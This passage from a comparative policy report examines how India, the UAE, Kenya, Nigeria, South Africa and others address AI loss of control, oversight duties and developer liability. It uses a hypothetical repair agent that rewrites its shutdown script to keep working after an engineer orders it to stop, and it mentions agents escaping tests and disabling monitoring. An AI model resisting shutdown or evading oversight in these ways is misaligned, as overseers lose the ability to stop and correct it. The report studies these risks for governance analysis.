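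Some Emirati institutions have legal power over the companies they supervise. The Dubai International Financial Centre is a free zone with its own civil and commercial laws. Its data protection regulations include a condition on keeping control of AI systems, and in 2026 it introduced a framework for accredited bodies to certify compliance. The central bank's guidance calls for financial institutions to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. These rules mainly concern companies that use AI. Schwab and colleagues found no Emirati duty to report serious AI incidents.

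In the UAE, a duty on developers would apply to the state-backed Technology Innovation Institute and the company G42, which both develop large language models, though neither is at the frontier. The government could require them to test for deception now, without waiting for an agreement with the United States.

### One agent, four rules

Schwab and colleagues compare the Indian and Emirati wording with an assessment framework from the Australian state of New South Wales and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. All four texts address loss of control, but no two have the same threshold or trigger.

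| Text | What triggers it | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati ethics guidelines (categorical) | a system's ability to hurt, destroy or deceive people on its own | not specified |
| New South Wales framework (operational) | an agency's assessment of an AI system | state government agencies |
| Indian guidelines (procedural) | a critical decision point | not specified; in practice, whoever deploys the system |
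| EU code of practice (duty not to proceed) | a developer's assessment that the risk is too high | developers that have signed the code |

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to schedule repairs. Halfway through a job, an engineer tells the agent to stop. The agent rewrites the script that would have shut it down, finishes the job and then stops, without causing a power cut or hurting anyone.

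The Emirati prohibition may not cover the agent's open resistance, which neither hurt nor deceived anyone, although it clearly fell short of the separate guideline on controllability. The agent would have been deceptive if it had told the engineer that it was stopping and then carried on. Strictly speaking, it would have violated the prohibition earlier, as soon as it became *able* to deceive someone on its own, but nobody had a test that would have detected that ability.

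New South Wales has the closest match. Under its framework, assessors ask whether people can shut a system down without resistance, and whether the system shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. The framework also includes limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch. The agent would have failed if it had rewritten its shutdown script during the assessment. But only state agencies have to use the framework, so a private electricity company could skip it. An agent might also behave well during the assessment and resist later.

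Under the Indian guidelines, the need for human review depends on what the agent was about to do. Routine repairs might not involve a critical decision, and so might not need review. If the agent was about to cut power to a whole district, a person should be able to intervene first. But that person can do little if the agent ignores their decision. A circuit breaker, which the committee also suggests, would work better in this case, provided the agent could not reach it.

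The EU code applies to the developer that trained the underlying model. If that developer had signed the code and saw the same behaviour in its own tests, it would have to assess the risk and not proceed if the risk was too high. This could protect every customer, including those in Delhi and Abu Dhabi. But developers make this assessment themselves, and two of them could disagree about whether the same rewritten script was serious enough to delay a release. If the behaviour first appeared at the electricity company, the developer might not hear about it.

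### Safety clauses beside the adoption agenda

Indian commentators mostly saw the guidelines as a decision in favour of innovation. One of the seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation before caution when other things are equal. The law firm AZB & Partners emphasised this in the title of *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines With Deliberate Focus On Enabling Innovation* (2025). A news report carried by LexisNexis, *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), took much the same view.

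In its *AI governance guidelines*, the consultancy EY also saw a gamble on innovation, but it highlighted the emphasis on human control. It discussed control under a heading on human accountability and the legal personality of AI. These mainly concern who pays when something goes wrong, which a court can decide even if the engineers could have stopped the system at any time.

The government has since described the guidelines in stricter terms. In December 2025 Jitin Prasada, a junior technology minister, told the upper house of parliament that they do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, as Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025) reported. Existing laws restrict some deployments, but the guidelines are voluntary and can't prohibit any. Two months later the government's press office issued a summary for the AI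 summit in New Delhi, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). The summary changed the committee's "require human oversight" to "mandating human oversight" in sensitive and critical sectors, although this was still only a recommendation.

Emirati officials have been moving in a different direction since 2022. The UAE Government's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025) is a white paper based on a discussion among ministers, technology executives and researchers. It describes AI as "simply a tool" that reflects the values of the people who make and use it. On this view, it makes little sense to worry about AI deceiving people on its own. The paper treats public fear as one of the biggest issues. The participants preferred regulating how people use AI over regulating what goes into a model, partly because developers can't yet fully explain a model's output. They also heard that current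 language models cannot reason or plan, which is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

Official policy still includes safety. The UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has principles on safety and human oversight, alongside the goal of making the country a leader in AI by 2031. Safety is also one of six principles in the UAE Government's *UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Cabral (2024) reported on that policy for The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, in *UAE's new international AI policy aims to prevent misuse of technology*, which gave the sixth principle as "security" and the danger as misuse. The difference may only be one of translation, but it presented the policy to English-speaking readers as one about people who abuse AI.

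The incentives for adoption are much more specific. The UAE Government's *Dubai Universal Blueprint for AI* (2026) has a target of adding 100 billion dirhams a year to the emirate's economy. Dubai's crown prince has promised to evaluate every government entity on how it integrates AI into its work, according to Dubai AI Week's *Outcomes of the Week* (2025). If a department head delays a project because nobody can show that the system will stop when told to, they can cite a voluntary principle, but their department may get a worse evaluation.

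The Emirati newspaper Aletihad has published both confident and alarmed views of AI. In *Behind UAE's AI growth is a governance model built to safeguard ethics* (Ghaith, 2026), Khaled Alnuaimi of the government's National Experts Programme defended the country's approach as a structured, layered model in which innovation and accountability advance together. The newspaper also reported a warning from Lia Lungu, a governance specialist who believes that complete alignment between AI and human values is mathematically impossible and wants leaders to slow down before they deploy systems that can improve themselves. Her mathematical claim is stronger than most researchers would accept, but she addressed frontier risk directly, which the official texts largely avoid.

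Zawya's *Dubai leads the charge in AI ethics and data governance* reports a blunter view of voluntary rules from a Dubai government event. Al Falasi, who was describing work on a plan for the emirate, said nobody would abide by a framework unless it became law. That may be too pessimistic given the Roads and Transport Authority's use of a voluntary toolkit, although the authority first had to make the toolkit compulsory.

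## Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa: development first, with demanding drafts

Unlike the voluntary Indian and Emirati texts, bills drafted by lawmakers in Kenya and Nigeria would put legal duties on companies that provide AI. South Africa's government has tried to write a national policy first. Officials in all three countries talk about AI mainly as a means of development, and the dangers they mention are mostly ones their citizens already face, such as disinformation and lost jobs. The Kenyan bill would still be demanding for a company in Nairobi, but it would require very little of the San Francisco company that sold it the model.

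### What African governments emphasise

The widest survey of official language is an essay from July 2026. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union (AU) made between 2023 and 2026. They also read AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the AU. (Their introduction mentions twelve countries, but the results cover 13.)

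The essay divides AI safety into two kinds, which it calls proximate and structural. Proximate safety covers harm from existing systems, including disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. Structural safety covers longer-term dangers: power concentrated in a few states or companies, weaker democratic accountability and human oversight, and advanced systems pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare. Misalignment is therefore in the same category as the political influence of large technology companies, and the essay does not score it separately.

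Iluobe and Selvan coded every document by hand because they judged the collection too small and varied for automated analysis. For each strategy, they recorded the tone (enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious), the emphasis on development, the prominence of safety, and how specific the plans for institutions and enforcement were. They sorted governments' speeches into three groups. "Development Champions" present AI as a source of growth and say little about risk, "Governance Advocates" put more weight on ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" combine ambition with some substantive discussion of governance.

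All 14 strategies scored high on development. So did the speeches of every government except Morocco's, which scored medium. Nigeria, for instance, ties AI to its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy. Safety scores varied much more, and six of the 14 strategies scored low.

| Government | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | instrumental | medium-high | medium-high | Governance Advocate |
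| Nigeria | instrumental | high | medium | Strategic Balancer |
| South Africa | cautious | medium | medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Morocco | cautious | high | high | Governance Advocate |
| Ethiopia | instrumental | medium-high | low | Development Champion |
| African Union | instrumental | medium-high | medium-high | Governance Advocate |

Nigeria's strategy scored high because it has a formal framework for assessing risk and explicit categories of risk. The score measures how prominent ethics, governance and risk management are in general, so a high score doesn't mean that Nigerian officials wrote about models escaping control. Across the whole collection, Iluobe and Selvan found that discussion of safety centred on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, with little on structural risks. They suggest one reason is that a breach of privacy has a victim and usually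 a regulator, whereas a government that worries about the concentration of power may not know which rule to write.

Iluobe and Selvan's own evidence complicates the finding a little. Kenya's strategy treats the power of platforms and "data colonialism" (foreign companies extracting a country's data for their own profit) as governance problems. Both are about dependence and concentrated power, which they count as structural. Kenyan officials therefore seem to have taken up the part of the structural category closest to Turkey's concern with autonomy, but not the part about misaligned systems.

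The sample is small, with 35 documents from 11 sources, or about three each, so one unusual speech could move a government into another group. Iluobe and Selvan included only occasions where AI was the main subject, and left out some material because of language. They don't report whether two people coding the same text reached the same result. Some of the codes also barely distinguish the strategies, since 13 of the 14 are rated "substantive" in depth. Ethiopia's strategy scores medium-high on safety in the results, yet the discussion puts Ethiopia among the countries that concentrate on adoption.

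These problems matter most for the ranking of countries. The emphasis on development is so uniform that a few coding mistakes would not change that finding. The near-absence of frontier risks is also plausible, but the essay's wording is less careful towards the end, where "little attention" to structural risks becomes seemingly none.

### What the Kenyan bill demands

The text of Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill came out on 19 February 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, the High Court had issued an order on an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. iAfrica, a news site, linked the bill to growing concern about deepfakes before future elections. The Senate's summary, *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (Parliament of Kenya, 2026), gives other reasons, including the originality of academic and creative work,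 job losses and children's use of AI.

The bill, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, would create an independent AI Commissioner who could inspect systems, demand records and issue fines. The Commissioner would sort AI systems into four risk levels. Systems posing "severe threats" would be illegal. The high-risk level would include systems used in health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration.

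Before deploying a high-risk system, its provider or deployer would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights, and add safeguards, including human oversight. They would have to keep records of training data, inputs and outputs for at least five years. Providers would also have to report to the Commissioner every year. If a system was likely to affect employment, the company would have to estimate how many jobs it might displace and help with retraining.

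Skipping the risk assessment could lead to penalties that are serious for a start-up: a fine of up to five million shillings (roughly $40,000), two years in prison, or both. Directors who knew about an offence and did not try to prevent it would also be guilty.

The bill does not mention loss of control or misalignment. The closest provision, clause 32, requires anyone who designs or deploys an AI system to provide for human oversight of critical decisions. A qualified person must be able to "intervene or override the system's outputs" where a decision may affect human rights, safety or the well-being of society. The requirement is not limited to high-risk systems, and it addresses a good deal of passive loss of control. But a person may be able to override an output, such as a refused loan, without being able to stop the system that produced it.

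In the earlier example, an electricity company's repair agent rewrote its shutdown script and finished the job. The company might not have to assess the agent in advance, because energy is not one of the seven sectors on the high-risk list, although regulations could add it. Clause 32 would still apply if the repairs affected safety, and an agent that ignored an engineer would be good evidence that the company had not made intervention possible. But the minister responsible for ICT would first have to define "critical decisions".

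Enforcement would also be awkward. Failing to provide the oversight in clause 32 is not on the list of criminal offences, though the Commissioner could issue an enforcement notice. The list does cite clause 32, but for the duty to assess effects on jobs, which is in clause 33. The penalties are also misnumbered, since they apply to offences under section 34, while the offences are in clause 35. These mistakes are easy to correct, and the law firm Oraro, in its clause-by-clause comments on the bill, found the punishments reasonable and proportionate.

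The ban on severe threats might be more useful against frontier risks than anything in clause 32. The bill leaves the details to regulations, so a Commissioner could recommend that the ban cover models that resist shutdown or help people make biological weapons. This wouldn't require a change to the law, but someone in the Commissioner's office would have to think of it, and there would have to be some way to test a model built by an American company.

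### The supplier outside the bill

Lyla Latif of the University of Nairobi considers this last problem the bill's most important structural gap. In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, Latif (2026) points out that a Kenyan bank using a credit-scoring tool built on a foreign language model would have duties as a deployer, but the company that made the model would have none. The EU, by contrast, places duties on the companies that make such models. Latif also describes a Kenyan hospital using a diagnostic tool whose model was trained in the United States, adjusted in Ireland and delivered by a cloud company incorporated in the Netherlands. If the tool missed a disease, the hospital's Kenyan supplier would be liable, but the people who decided what the model could detect would not.

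Latif may be overstating this slightly. The bill defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name, and it does not explicitly require them to be in Kenya. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Kenyans under its own name, so a lawyer could argue that it is a provider there. That argument fails for a model hidden inside a Kenyan company's product, which is Latif's main case. The Commissioner's powers to enter premises and demand documents would also be hard to use on a company that has no premises or documents in Kenya.

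The briefing suggests two precedents. The EU makes compliance a condition of access to its market, and South Korea's AI law puts duties on foreign operators whose services Koreans use. Kenya's market is much smaller than the EU's, so a developer might leave rather than comply. Leaving would be harder if many countries imposed the same duty.

Latif wants rules for foundation models (large models that other companies build on). The briefing's reasons are the quality of training data, energy costs, the profits that leave Kenya, and "the alignment of model values with Kenyan constitutional values", not loss of control. Alignment here means agreement with a country's law, so a model could do exactly what its American developer intended and still be misaligned. But the rules would apply to the models themselves, and once Kenya had rules that reached developers, it could also use them to ask about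 deception and shutdown.

### How the bill stalled

The bill had its first reading on 2 April. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, an entry on the parliamentary tracking site Mzalendo, later listed it at the second-reading stage, with no recorded vote. In July the government still seemed committed to legislation. *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) described a plan to combine a dedicated AI bill with tighter cybercrime law.

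By mid-October the Senate's ICT committee had rejected Nyamu's text. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported that the committee thought the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi had some sympathy. Most Kenyan AI companies are start-ups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care, lending or education, with thin margins and no compliance department. (The article also mentions a separate AI Authority and fines based on turnover, neither of which is in the Senate's summary of the bill.)

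The committee had a reasonable point about cost, which results partly from the gap Latif identified. Because the bill puts nearly all the work on whoever offers or uses an AI product in Kenya, a five-person company would have to assess a model it did not build and can't inspect. A model-level rule with a high threshold would exempt that company and apply to a handful of foreign developers instead. This alternative appears in neither the committee's objections nor Ngugi's article.

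On 4 December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported the committee's recommendation that the Senate not proceed with the bill. A recommendation isn't a vote, so the bill had not formally failed, but its prospects were poor. The same day, *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes* (Whitehead, 2026) described a government technical committee's proposal for defending against people who use AI to attack or deceive. This protection against misuse seems to have better prospects than the bill's duties on providers.

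### Nigeria's bill and South Africa's withdrawn draft

Nigeria's AI rules are part of a larger bill on the digital economy and online government. They would also require AI providers to assess their systems, but, as in Brazil, a company could do this thoroughly without testing for a frontier risk. The risk categories in Nigeria's strategy would be an obvious starting point for regulators, and Iluobe and Selvan's reading suggests that using them would lead regulators to focus on familiar harms.

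On 9 July the bill seemed close to completion, judging by ThisDay's headline, *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). The headline is a forecast and does not show that the bill became law, and Brazilian and Indonesian officials have missed similar deadlines.

South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft policy in April 2026 because its reference list included academic works that do not exist. He said the most likely explanation was that AI had invented them and nobody had checked properly. Invented references are an ordinary malfunction, but the failure to catch them before publication is closer to passive loss of control. People did later find the error and could still correct it.

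The draft followed a policy framework that the government had published for comment in 2024. The framework's provisional section on safety and security called for "robust cybersecurity protocols to safeguard AI systems" and for ways to identify and reduce the risks associated with AI. The cybersecurity protocols would protect AI systems from people, while the broader call to reduce risks could cover advanced AI acting against its developers' wishes but is too general to show that the drafters had considered this. Iluobe and Selvan classified South Africa's official approach as cautious but did not say whether they had read the framework or the withdrawn draft.

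### "Safety" in the African agenda

South Africa nominated nobody to the advisory panels of the International AI Safety Report, but its researchers know the report well. Several, including staff of the Human Sciences Research Council, a public body, helped write *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), the main African statement on AI safety. The paper calls the report's 2025 edition the field's gold standard and uses its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

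Under these categories, they list many risks that the Bletchley governments hardly mentioned. Malicious use includes facial recognition used by governments that don't tolerate opposition, abusive deepfakes of women, and the influence of Chinese and American companies over African infrastructure. Systemic risks include the loss of call-centre work, the water that data centres consume, and electronic waste at the Agbogbloshie dump in Ghana. Without these, a definition would omit most of the harm that AI is likely to do in Africa soon. The disadvantage is that a government could do a great deal for "AI safety" in this sense without examining a frontier model.

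Segun and colleagues took their organising scheme from the 2025 report, which defines loss of control, and like the report they put reliability and bias under malfunctions. More surprisingly, they moved "loss of control" from malfunctions to malicious use, in a heading it shares with militarisation and abuse. The text under that heading covers autonomous drones that kill civilians by accident, armed groups that might hijack military AI, mercenaries who use AI without oversight, and terrorist propaganda. This reframes the report's idea, because when militants capture a drone, for example, control passes from its owner to them.

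Ignorance doesn't explain this, because Segun and colleagues define alignment accurately in a footnote and mention deception by more capable systems. Another footnote cites an Anthropic experiment on whether models could act as insider threats, which is among the most direct studies of misalignment. But they attach that footnote to a passage on AI tools that make mistakes in mathematics or don't suit local needs. There, "misaligned" describes a product that fits its users badly.

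The agenda makes five proposals. African governments should base AI safety on human rights, with particular attention to the people most exposed to economic harm. The continent should have its own AI safety institute. Schools, universities and civil society should teach people about AI and its risks. An early-warning system should detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages. The AU should hold an annual forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

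Of these, the institute could do most about frontier risks. It would mainly test models developed in Africa, but Segun and colleagues also want it to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. That would be difficult because, according to an estimate they cite, Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers. The institute would probably need access from the developers or from a foreign government. The forum might help with that, because one of its tasks would be to negotiate collectively with global technology companies for better safeguards. The early-warning system, as they describe it, would look for harmful content, so it would not detect an agent that broke into a bank's network without producing any.

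The forum builds on the AU's Continental AI Strategy of 2024, which calls for an annual conference on AI safety and security. The strategy also calls for governments to make new rules on the "safety and security challenges of advanced and complex AI Systems". This phrase is the closest that any of the African policy texts discussed here comes to the vocabulary of frontier AI risk. It treats advanced systems as a separate problem, though the strategy doesn't explain what they might do. The AU has since appointed experts to advise on AI, peace and security, but member states don't have to turn the strategy into law.

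Segun and colleagues also use an international index to measure government action. Of the 41 African countries in the index, 11 (26.8 per cent) showed some activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. The data stop in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, so they provide a baseline but do not measure Africa's response to the summit.

Kenya was the only African country with evidence of activity in all three areas the index covers: government frameworks, government actions and work outside government. Part of the evidence is a passage in its Digital Masterplan on the need for assurance, before AI systems are widely deployed, that they operate in a controlled and well-understood manner. The wording resembles that of a 2016 US government research plan, so it may have reached Kenya long before the summits, as the rule against deception apparently reached the UAE. Kenya also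 belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, although it has no institute of its own.

### Agents in the Kenyan press

The Standard, one of Kenya's main newspapers, reported on the International AI Safety Report 2026 at least twice. Kimaiyo's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* connected the report with Kenya's own plans. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, also by Kimaiyo, led with the pace of AI development. Neither article covers the AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests later that year.

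Those incidents were also missing from a list of 13 headlines from five days in October on Techweez, the Kenyan technology site that published Ngugi's article on the rejected bill. Four were about AI: the bill, a Google tool for making apps, the bankruptcy of the photo agency Getty Images, and the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of plotting to record executives. Another reported that Microsoft had just closed its Africa Development Centre in Nairobi, which is relevant to concerns about depending on foreign companies. Five days of headlines from one site are weak evidence about the Kenyan press in general.

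## What is kept, reframed and dropped across countries, and why

Of the eight countries, only India names "loss of control" in its main official guidance on AI. None has a national law that makes the developer of a model responsible for it. The table compares the countries' official texts and statements on the three questions of name, mechanism and duty.

| Country | Named? | Mechanism described? | Duty? |
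|---|---|---|---|
| India | yes | partly: unpredictable systems, and systems too fast to oversee | none; the committee recommended human oversight |
| UAE | no | partly: systems that hurt or deceive people on their own | voluntary, apart from a data protection condition in one Dubai free zone |
| Indonesia | no, though officials speak of human control | passive form only, in speeches | none; two regulations await a signature |
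| Brazil | no; "systemic risk" appears with another meaning | fragments, such as opacity that makes a system hard to control | in a pending bill, for harm to rights; in force for the courts' own tools |
| Kenya | no | passive form only: a power to override outputs | in a bill that a Senate committee wants to shelve |
| Nigeria | no sign of it | no sign of it | in a bill, for risks in general |
| Turkey | no | no | none; the planned assessments still need a law |
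| South Africa | no | no | none; the minister withdrew the draft policy |

The labels kept, reframed and dropped work well for the top and bottom of the table. In the middle, the name and the mechanism come apart. Emirati drafters, writing before the Bletchley summit, described part of the danger without the name, and an Indonesian deputy minister did the same in 2026. A search for the phrase "loss of control" would miss them both. (Nigeria's row rests on less evidence than the others.)

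### A count across twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues made a similar comparison on a larger scale. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for rules on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing AI, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 texts. They also recorded 205 absences, where a completed search found nothing on a subject. South Africa therefore appears in the results as having no relevant provisions, rather than as missing data. An AI model proposed most of the classifications, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each country.

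Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, which come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules. The UAE has two, India has one, and Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa have none. Turkey and Indonesia are not in the sample.

Loss of control appears in eleven provisions on risk assessment, compared with 21 each for fundamental rights and cybersecurity. Five of the eleven loss-of-control provisions apply specifically before a model's release, and all five are in EU texts. Another four assign assessment to a public authority, which typically monitors from outside and has no power over the release. CBRN uplift also appears in eleven provisions, six of which apply before release. Five of those six are European, and the other is in a voluntary testing framework from Singapore.

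Schwab and colleagues built their framework partly from EU law, which they acknowledge helps the EU look complete. This bias probably matters less for loss of control, because they included any provision on it, even in texts otherwise about AI in general. But an ordinary rule that lets an official overrule a welfare algorithm doesn't meet their definition, so their count misses much of how governments reframe the idea.

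Their work on definitions suggests one reason why the idea is hard to fit into existing rules. They found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or something close to it in seventeen jurisdictions, though only five of the twenty binding texts in the sample contain one. The defined term is "generative AI" in 27 of the definitions and "general-purpose AI" in only eight. More than two thirds don't mention the ability to do many kinds of task, and most jurisdictions describe the technology partly or wholly by the content it produces. That approach suits a rule on deepfakes but is less useful for an agent that switches off its own monitoring, since the agent may not produce any objectionable content.

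### What newspapers covered before the agents

Drafters who never read a technical report could still have met these ideas in a newspaper. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied news coverage of AI in 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o, an AI model, identified the articles that described effects of AI and summarised the harmful effects, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

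The researchers' category of existential risk includes human extinction, loss of control and misalignment. It accounted for 3.58 per cent of the summaries they sorted by hand. It appeared in 7.24 per cent of the articles on harms, compared with 50.6 per cent for societal risks such as job losses and political deception. The 7.24 per cent is probably a little high, because when the researchers checked GPT-4o against their own sorting, it found 95 per cent of the existential risks, but a quarter of the summaries it put in that category belonged elsewhere. The published instructions to GPT-4o also define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone copied the text from the category above. GPT-4o seems to have used the label rather than the definition, since otherwise it would have agreed with the researchers far less often.

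Existential risk appeared in about 9 per cent of the articles from Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 per cent of those from North America. Africa had the lowest share. "The Middle East" here means Israel and Turkey, and the sample has only 115 Turkish articles and none from Brazil, Indonesia or the UAE. Still, existential risk was a minor subject in the North American press too, so newspapers elsewhere were not leaving out a topic that was prominent there.

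The same team compared six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The category closest to misalignment was the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, which appeared in 14.8 per cent of Indian articles on harms, 18.4 per cent of South African ones and 20.1 per cent of American ones. Because this category includes both models that pursue their own goals and models that work badly, these differences are weak evidence about coverage of misalignment. The South African figure also comes from only 206 articles, nearly three quarters of them from one outlet, the Daily Maverick. South African coverage gave more attention to socioeconomic and environmental harm than coverage in the other five countries, at 44.7 per cent.

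In a newer study, *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared news about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They found that the North American stories more often carried a message of caution, but North American news was gloomier on other subjects too. Once they allowed for tone, the gap in caution fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5. An Indian reader may therefore have seen calmer stories about AI partly because Indian papers were calmer in general. The articles they studied end in September 2024, so all three studies describe the press before OpenAI's agents made news. The Indonesian coverage from 2026 suggests that a new count would give different results.

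### What loss of control turns into

When part of the idea survives, it usually becomes human oversight of a particular use of AI. In India, Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia, the person who should be able to step in works for the bank, hospital or ministry that uses the system. This arrangement assumes the system will obey. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing. Only the four on controllability would check that assumption, and ninety of the 136 let the organisation do its own checking.

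Officials in Indonesia, Turkey and India also treat dangerous agents as a cybersecurity problem. The same defences help whether a criminal sent the agent or it acted on its own, but fixing the vulnerability does not stop a misaligned model from being sold.

The third change is in whose control is at stake. In 2026 the US government blocked access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports that the block drew attention to what such a model might be able to do. But most of the international concern was that Washington held a "kill switch" over a technology other countries relied on. People abroad concluded that they should depend less on the United States.

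This meaning of control can conflict with the technical one. Someone worried about misalignment wants a switch that reliably turns off a dangerous model, but a minister whose hospitals run on the model sees that switch as the danger. Giving each country its own switch could satisfy both, but it would do nothing about a copy of the model running somewhere else.

The evidence for the reaction is fairly thin. The Stanford programme based its account on its own research, research at the Carnegie Endowment, and a workshop the two held on 17 June with experts from universities, companies and civil society. The programme doesn't name any government that objected, or say which countries lost access or for how long. Its account is better evidence of how specialists saw the reaction than of what ministers in Turkey or Indonesia thought.

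The fear existed before the block. A year earlier, Anthony (2025) had asked in *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut* what would happen to health care, benefits or electricity grids that ran on foreign cloud services if somebody cut off access. After Fable, people with this worry could point to an example.

### The wish to catch up

Wanting AI doesn't explain why these governments differ in how they treat its dangers, because they all want it. India and the UAE are among the keenest to spread AI through their economies, yet their guidance comes closest to addressing loss of control.

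Countries with smaller AI industries haven't drafted weaker rules. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Chile have written bills that would require developers or other providers to assess and test their systems, while Japan and Singapore, which have much larger industries to protect, rely on guidance and voluntary tools. Schwab and colleagues ask whether countries with smaller industries tend to regulate more ambitiously, but leave the question open because they have so few cases.

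The wish to catch up helps explain why none of the bills has passed. Kenyan senators thought their country's bill was too burdensome for a young industry. In Chile, universities, companies and civil society all opposed the government's bill at public hearings, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not pushed it forward. Even in Canada, a rich country, an expert attributed the reluctance to pass a general AI law to the priority given to commercialisation.

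This pressure weakens duties of every kind, but it should weaken rules about frontier models least, because those rules would spare local start-ups. A government that cared only about its own companies might be expected to regulate the developers in San Francisco first. It might hold back for fear that a developer would withdraw its model, but that fear is more about losing access than about catching up.

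### Copied laws

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for risky uses of AI and another for general-purpose models. Outside South Korea, the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined took up the rules on uses, and none adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name. This may be partly because the European Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so anyone who followed it was copying a law about uses. Kenya's four levels of risk and the Turkish ministry's preference for sorting systems by risk both look like that kind of borrowing.

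Brazil fits this pattern less well. Its senators wrote rules for general-purpose models but chose to define systemic risk by harm to rights, even if nobody recorded the reason.

South Korea is not one of the eight countries, but it is the best test of this explanation because it has a binding law with duties tied to the model. The threshold is 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. Yet Schwab and colleagues found that the law names no catastrophic risk. It refers to matters such as critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability, although South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control in its mandate. A legislature can evidently adopt the thresholds and duties of a frontier-risk law without naming the catastrophic risks, so if Brazil or Kenya passed a rule aimed at developers, it would not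 necessarily cover loss of control.

Copying can also preserve frontier risks, as it did in the UAE. The country's guideline against AI systems that autonomously deceive people repeats wording from an earlier British proposal, including the idea of a system acting by itself. Whether copying keeps these risks depends a lot on which text the drafters used.

### Regulators already in place

Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with some part in governing AI. Of these, 113 existed before they took on AI, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. The older bodies start with the people and organizations they already supervise. Brazil's judicial council wrote rules for courts, its electoral court wrote rules for campaigns, and the Emirati central bank wrote guidance for banks, but none of the three supervises a frontier developer.

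This explains why duties fall on the users of AI, and why the cybersecurity agency would handle an escaped AI agent in Jakarta. It also explains some of the gaps in the rules. A regulator that adopts an existing reporting rule also adopts the conditions that trigger it, so an AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and causes no suspicious payment may never have to be reported.

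Governments get more enforceable policies in return. The Emirati central bank's note is only guidance, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence, so the note has more force than many AI strategies. Schwab and colleagues warn against calling the whole pattern a failure, because these governments may have decided to regulate the part of the chain they can reach.

The explanation accounts less well for what drafters worry about. Kenya's bill would create a new AI Commissioner but doesn't mention loss of control. In Australia, the New South Wales framework that asks whether a system resists being shut down came from the state's Department of Customer Service, which is not a dedicated AI regulator. The cause could also run the other way, since an official who already thinks of a rogue agent as a kind of hacker will naturally assign it to the cyber agency. Schwab and colleagues offer the link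 to existing institutions as a hypothesis, and it should probably be treated as one for now.

### Sovereignty

By May 2025, Brazil and India had put hundreds of millions of dollars into computing infrastructure of their own, according to Anthony. Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, thought AI was too consequential to import because it shapes "what you think, how you think, and how you operate". This closely resembles the Turkish worry about relying on foreign systems for knowledge. Anthony points out that chip companies encourage this way of thinking because a country that wants its own AI has to buy a lot of hardware.

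The proposed remedies concern the supply of AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or mix suppliers. Each could give a country more say over the AI it uses, but would not make a misaligned model behave better.

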